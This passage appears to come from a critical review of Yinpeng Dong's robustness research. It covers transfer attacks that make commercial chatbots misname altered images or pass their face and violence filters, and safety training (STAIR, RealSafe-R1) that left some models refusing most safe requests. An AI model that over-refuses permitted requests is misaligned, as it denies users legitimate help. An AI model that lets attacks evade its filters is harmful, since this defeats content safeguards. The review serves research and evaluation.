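The results below are for 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack (%) | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 (%) | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ℓ∞ adversarial training | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 0.01 |
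| DiffPure (cleans images with a diffusion model) | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 0.60 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 9.76 |
| With the preliminary step | 88.18 | 80.07 | 84.76 | 9.86 |
| The same, faster version | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 1.43 |

The main result is 75.67%, achieved by the faster version, which predicts the noise for all ten labels at once. This version beats adversarial training by 4.77 percentage points, or about 24 images, but takes about 140 times as long. With so few test images, chance alone could move either score by almost four points.

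The larger doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. Computing exact gradients through the preliminary step takes a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues mostly used BPDA, an approximation that runs the step normally but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. They could compare BPDA with exact gradients only after cutting the step from five rounds to one, where accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA. This is good evidence that BPDA is a close substitute for one round, but they assume that it is for five.

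*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that BPDA is much less effective against related defences that clean the image with a diffusion model, because the cleaning alters even unattacked images too much for the approximation to hold. The preliminary step makes smaller changes, which should help, but they can still reach 8/255, the attacker's whole perturbation budget.

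DiffPure's falling scores are another reason for caution. Its developers reported about 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, but Chen and colleagues reduced that to 44.53% by attacking with exact gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 46.84%. According to *ADBM* (2024), even the re-tests, apparently including Chen's, used too few steps or too few random samples.

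The diffusion classifier's figures come from its own developers, and the paper lists both RealAI and Tsinghua as affiliations for Dong and Zhu. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) also reports high robustness for another diffusion classifier, built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. This supports the general idea but doesn't re-test Chen's model. RobustBench's rules would exclude Chen's model both for its randomness and for its optimisation loop.

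StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values one by one, reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 2.93%. The diffusion classifier without its preliminary step scored 93.55%, the same as with no attack. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence works against threats it never trained on. But the attack may not have worked properly, since it had no effect on the classifier's accuracy.

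A proof would settle such doubts, and the group has one for a related classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) classify thousands of noisy copies of an image and choose the most common answer. The larger the majority, the larger the change to the image that provably cannot alter that answer, apart from a small chance of error because the number of copies is finite. The correct answer was guaranteed for 82.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 images against any change with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.25, and for 70.7% against any change up to 0.5.

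These guarantees do not confirm the 75.67%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and moving each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, far outside the guaranteed range. At 1.0 the share was already down to 38.2%. Certification is also very expensive. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, one image takes 100 million runs of the network. (The paper gives a billion, ten times what its own formula yields.)

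### Beyond small pixel changes

Real attackers seldom have to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. They can put a sticker on a road sign or hold an object at an odd angle, and bad weather can cause errors without an attacker. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this, calling robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient. Dong has responded by testing other kinds of change.

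ViewFool, which Dong and others published in 2022, builds a three-dimensional model of an object from photographs and searches for a range of viewpoints that make a classifier fail, without altering the object. The group used it to make ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 images from such viewpoints, which Liu and colleagues included in ARES-Bench. The best of the 55 models, a ConvNextL pretrained on a larger image collection, scored 27.3% on ImageNet-V, compared with 86.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

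Adversarial training, the defence that does best against small pixel changes, can make a model worse at recognising objects from unusual camera angles. It lowered ConvNextL's score on ImageNet-V from 22.0% to 12.8%, a much steeper fall than on ordinary photographs, where the score went from 84.3% to 78.1%. Liu and colleagues found a drop for every architecture they compared with and without adversarial training. Scores rose on some image sets with a changed artistic style, such as cartoons, probably because adversarial training makes a model rely more on shape and less on texture.

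In a 2023 CVPR paper, Dong and others applied a similar approach to self-driving cars, with a benchmark for systems that locate vehicles and pedestrians in three dimensions. They corrupted camera and laser scanner data to imitate problems such as snow and faulty sensors. Because such corruptions aren't designed to defeat a particular model, and scores are usually averaged over many of them, a system could do well in simulated snow and still fail against a deliberate attack.

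## Testing and training multimodal and language models

A multimodal model usually has two main parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a language model writes an answer from the embedding and the user's text. An attacker who changes the embedding enough can make the language model describe something that is not in the picture. A transfer attack can do this if a commercial model's encoder is similar enough to public ones.

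### The 2023 Bard study

In September 2023 Dong and colleagues tried this on Bard, then Google's chatbot. They altered 100 photographs from the 2017 competition, using three public vision encoders (ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2) as surrogates. Write fᵢ(x) for the embedding that encoder i produces from image x. The attack looks for

x* = arg max Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)‖², over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 16/255

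so it is untargeted and only pushes the embedding away from the original. Dong and colleagues ran 500 steps of the common weakness attack, combined with a method that varies the image's frequencies. They then gave the finished images to Bard with the request "Describe this image" and did not adjust them to its replies.

They counted an attack as successful only if Bard misnamed the main object, for example by describing a stone castle as two men. They ignored mistakes about number, colour or background, which excluded most of Bard's ordinary errors from the result. Bard correctly named the main object in all the unaltered photographs that it described.

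The same altered images also went to three other chatbots:

| Chatbot | Tested | Misnamed (of 100) | Refused (of 100) | Misnamed, as a share of images described | Misnamed or refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | September 2023 | 22 | 5 | 23% | 27 |
| Bing Chat | September 2023 | 26 | 30 | 37% | 56 |
| GPT-4V | October 2023 | 45 | 0 | 45% | 45 |
| ERNIE Bot | September 2023 | 86 | 0 | 86% | 86 |

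Dong and colleagues called Bard the most robust of the four, but their sample is too small to show that it is more robust than Bing Chat. For 22 successes in 100, the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 100), or about 4.1 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore roughly 14% to 30%, which includes Bing Chat's 26%.

The ranking also depends on how refusals are counted. Bing Chat rejected 30 altered images because it detected noise in them, and the study counts these as failed attacks. That makes sense if the danger is a false description. But a refusal also fails a blind user who relies on the chatbot, and if refusals are counted as failures, Bing Chat ranks below GPT-4V.

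A second attack adjusted the images until open multimodal models produced a chosen sentence. It fooled Bard only 10% of the time, perhaps because commercial and open models differ more in their language models than in their vision encoders. Using several encoders seemed to help. In a trial on 20 images, attacks using a single encoder each fooled Bard at most once, while an attack using all three fooled it four times. Altered images also sometimes got past Bard's two filters, one meant to block pictures of faces and the other violent or sexual images.

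### OpenAI's use of the images

According to Tsinghua University's biography of Dong, OpenAI used his momentum attack to evaluate o1. The primary source, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), is a study by OpenAI researchers of whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. The researchers did use Dong's work, but in the form of ready-made images from the Bard study. They showed these to a version of o1 that accepts pictures, supplied the class labels in the prompt, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

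The biography is therefore right that OpenAI used Dong's work, but misleading about which work. The common weakness attack that produced the images uses momentum, but it is a later and stronger method. OpenAI also did not run a new image attack on o1. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had adapted the images to their models, so this was a fairly mild test.

o1's accuracy on the altered images rose as it spent more computation on reasoning. It also rose on the unaltered versions, so some of the gain may come from better recognition in general and not from resistance to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) sets the o1 results beside those of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, and finds that adversarially trained versions of LLaVA were more robust on the same images. The comparison is rough, because LLaVA only described each picture and another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the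 label from the description.

### Adding more surrogates

The Bard study used three surrogates. Liu and colleagues, who published their scaling-law paper in 2024 and revised it in December 2025, went up to 64. They attacked image classifiers with a budget of 8/255 and tried to make each one see a chosen object, such as a cat or a ship. The success rate followed a simple rule:

success rate = α log T + C

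Here T is the number of surrogates, and α and C are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two. The rule must eventually fail, since the rate can't exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to keep the rate from reaching that limit.

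They also prove that the attack's loss approaches the best achievable loss at a rate of 1/T if the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution. They acknowledge that their surrogates do not meet this condition, so the theorem makes the trend plausible but does not predict its logarithmic form.

Adding surrogates works less well with a simple attack. When Liu and colleagues averaged many models in the ordinary momentum attack, the models' gradients conflicted and largely cancelled out, so the image hardly changed. The common weakness attack avoids this problem, and adding surrogates to it raised success by over 70 percentage points against the denoiser from Dong's team and by over 20 against adversarially trained models.

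For commercial chatbots, Liu and colleagues used 12 CLIP encoders and moved each image's embedding towards that of a picture of the chosen object. These are some of the success rates in per cent:

| Chosen object | GPT-4o, 8/255 | GPT-4o, 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58 | 99 | 91 | 92 |
| Bird | 56 | 97 | 80 | 83 |
| Ship | 57 | 91 | 79 | 82 |
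| Deer | 40 | 89 | 74 | 82 |
| Car | 22 | 52 | 42 | 50 |

The paper's headline success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o holds for three of the five objects, at the larger budget. It also depends on a lenient rule that counts an attack as successful if the chatbot's description mentions the chosen object at all. A description of a castle with a cat in front of it would count under this rule but not in the Bard study. Under a stricter rule, which also rejects images that look badly distorted, the success rate at 8/255 was above 30% for most objects. Because the two studies define success differently, the difference between Bard's 22% and GPT-4o's 99% does not show that chatbots became easier to fool.

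Li, Zhao and colleagues reported over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in a 2025 workshop paper, which *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) cites. Work on such attacks continued in 2026. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), for example, is about frontier multimodal models and cites Dong's image-shifting attack. But all the success rates given here are for models released by early 2025. They are good evidence that the weakness persisted in models after Bard, but they are little help in estimating how often an attack would succeed on the models in use at the end of 2026.

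### MultiTrust

A chatbot can name every object correctly and still leak a password or give a biased answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTrust*, built a benchmark for this wider range of failures and presented it at NeurIPS. Dong was a project leader and corresponding author. The benchmark covers five aspects:

- **Truthfulness:** whether answers are correct, including when a picture or question is misleading.
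- **Robustness:** whether the model copes with unusual or deliberately altered inputs.
- **Safety:** whether it avoids toxic or harmful output.
- **Fairness:** whether it avoids stereotypes and bias.
- **Privacy:** whether it recognises and protects personal information.

The benchmark has 32 tasks with about 23,000 image-text pairs, and the first study tested 21 models, four of them proprietary. When a question has a fixed answer, the benchmark scores accuracy by rules such as keyword matching. GPT-4 or another automatic classifier judges open-ended answers. In a sample that people also rated, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs.

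The most original part tests whether attaching a picture changes a model's behaviour when it should not. In one task, the conversation contains private details and the user then asks for them. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, refused 51% of the time with text alone, 25.7% with an irrelevant picture attached, and 1.5% with a relevant one. A text-only safety test would have missed most of this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also suspect that training on images can undo safety training in the underlying language model. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 both use Llama 2, but only mPLUG-Owl2's developers trained Llama 2 further when they added vision. MiniGPT-4 refused to describe 34% of a set of pornographic and violent images, while mPLUG-Owl2 refused none. The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled test, because the two models differ in other ways.

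Under an untargeted transfer attack, most models' accuracy at describing simple objects fell from over 90% to below 20%. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat held up much better, apparently because they have larger and more unusual vision encoders. Zhang and colleagues note that this protection can disappear if the attacker includes the same encoders among the surrogates.

The successor, MultiTrust-X, keeps the 32 tasks, extends the comparison to 30 models and gives each an average score from 0 to 100. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4V came first with 78.3, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (76.7) and the newer GPT-4o (76.6). The best open model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 66.3. More capable models tended to be more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.69), with many exceptions. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox,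 Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) independently found one such exception in Llama 3.2 Vision, which was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary pictures but lost less accuracy under attack.

An average over such different tasks can be misleading. Eleven of the 32 tasks count refusals in the model's favour, so a model that refused too readily would gain on all eleven. MultiTrust-X also compares eight existing methods for making models more trustworthy, none of which improved every aspect of trustworthiness. Training a model to refuse made it safer but often less helpful. Having it reason about the risk first made it about as safe and preserved more of its general usefulness.

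Dong also co-authored *DeceptionBench*, a benchmark for deceptive behaviour by AI in realistic situations. He lists it on his homepage among the group's NeurIPS papers for 2025.

### STAIR

Reasoning before refusing is the idea behind STAIR, a training method for language models that Dong and others presented at ICML in 2025. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to open its reply to a dangerous request with an apology. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, argue that this is a reflex, which fails when someone disguises the request. They train the model in three stages:

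1. **Learning the format.** GPT-4o rewrites answers to nearly 20,000 prompts, about half of them about safety, as a series of titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer. The model trains on these.
2. **Learning from its own reasoning.** For each new prompt the model tries several possible next steps, continues them to a final answer, and rates that answer. The ratings pass back to the earlier steps. Where two steps continue the same line of reasoning, the model trains to prefer the one with the higher value. Zhang and colleagues repeat this stage three times.
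3. **Searching at the time of use.** A separate scoring model, trained on the same data, compares several candidate answers and picks the best. This stage is optional and takes extra computation.

The rating in the second stage combines helpfulness H and safety S, both between −1 and 1:

R = S·H + 2S

This equals S(H + 2). Since H + 2 is never less than 1, R has the same sign as S, and any safe answer scores higher than any unsafe one. More helpful answers score higher if they are safe and lower if they are unsafe, because a harmful answer does more damage if it is useful. A polite refusal with S = 1 and H = −0.5 gets 1.5, while detailed criminal instructions with S = −1 and H = 1 get −3. The model supplies both ratings itself, which removes the need for an outside judge, but it may reward a dangerous answer that it wrongly rates as safe.

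The table compares STAIR without its third stage to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and covers disguised harmful requests. Helpfulness is the share of answers that an automatic judge preferred to GPT-4's.

| Model | Safety score | Helpfulness (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.41 | 25.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.47 | 9.2 | 72.0 |
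| Llama, STAIR | 0.88 | 38.7 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B, original | 0.38 | 20.1 | 87.5 |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.50 | 8.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen, STAIR | 0.85 | 26.3 | 85.8 |

Adding the third stage raised Llama's safety score to 0.94, level with Claude 3.5 on the same test. Asking the original models to reason step by step did not make them safer, so the training matters, not just the reasoning.

By these measures, STAIR did almost no harm to helpfulness, apart from Qwen's small loss in mathematics. A larger share of safety examples in the first stage made the model safer but less helpful, though it stayed above the original on both. The main results omit an important measure, how often the model refuses harmless requests. Such refusals may be a problem, because Qwen's score on a test of judgement about privacy fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round of training, and Zhang and colleagues blame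 excessive refusal for a much larger drop in a rival method.

### RealSafe-R1

Tsinghua University also writes that Dong's reasoning-based alignment method was "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1", a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This seems to refer to *RealSafe-R1*, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who list Tsinghua, RealAI, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University as their affiliations, but not DeepSeek. They trained five smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and not R1 itself. DeepSeek had made these smaller models by training existing models on R1's output.

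The method is also simpler than STAIR. Zhang and colleagues gave R1 harmful prompts with an instruction to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse if it found a clear one. They kept 15,000 responses that ended in a refusal and fine-tuned the smaller models on them once. They collected the prompts much as they had for STAIR, but used neither its search nor its preference training. The biography's claim is fair only in the loose sense that a group including Dong applied a related idea to models derived from R1. This does not show that DeepSeek adopted the method. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o in May 2024, and as higher with an added risk-control system.

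RealSafe-R1 shows the cost that STAIR's main results omit. XSTest, a standard set of prompts, includes 250 safe requests as well as 200 unsafe ones, and Zhang and colleagues report both:

| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe requests fully refused, before → after (%) | Safe requests fully answered, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5 → 85.5 | 78.4 → 18.4 |
| 7 billion | 35.5 → 98.0 | 90.0 → 9.6 |
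| 8 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 90.8 → 56.8 |
| 14 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 94.0 → 74.8 |
| 32 billion | 26.5 → 81.0 | 94.0 → 79.2 |

The 7-billion model now fully answers fewer than one safe request in ten, a steep drop that Zhang and colleagues describe as a slight increase in refusals. The likely cause is the training set, in which every prompt is harmful and every response is a refusal, so the models get no examples of harmless requests being answered.

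The paper's subtitle claim of safety "without Compromising Reasoning Capability" is more accurate. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of mathematics, science, programming and truthfulness rose from 69.7 to 70.3. The rise comes entirely from the truthfulness test, and without it the average fell from 71.0 to 69.9, a small loss.
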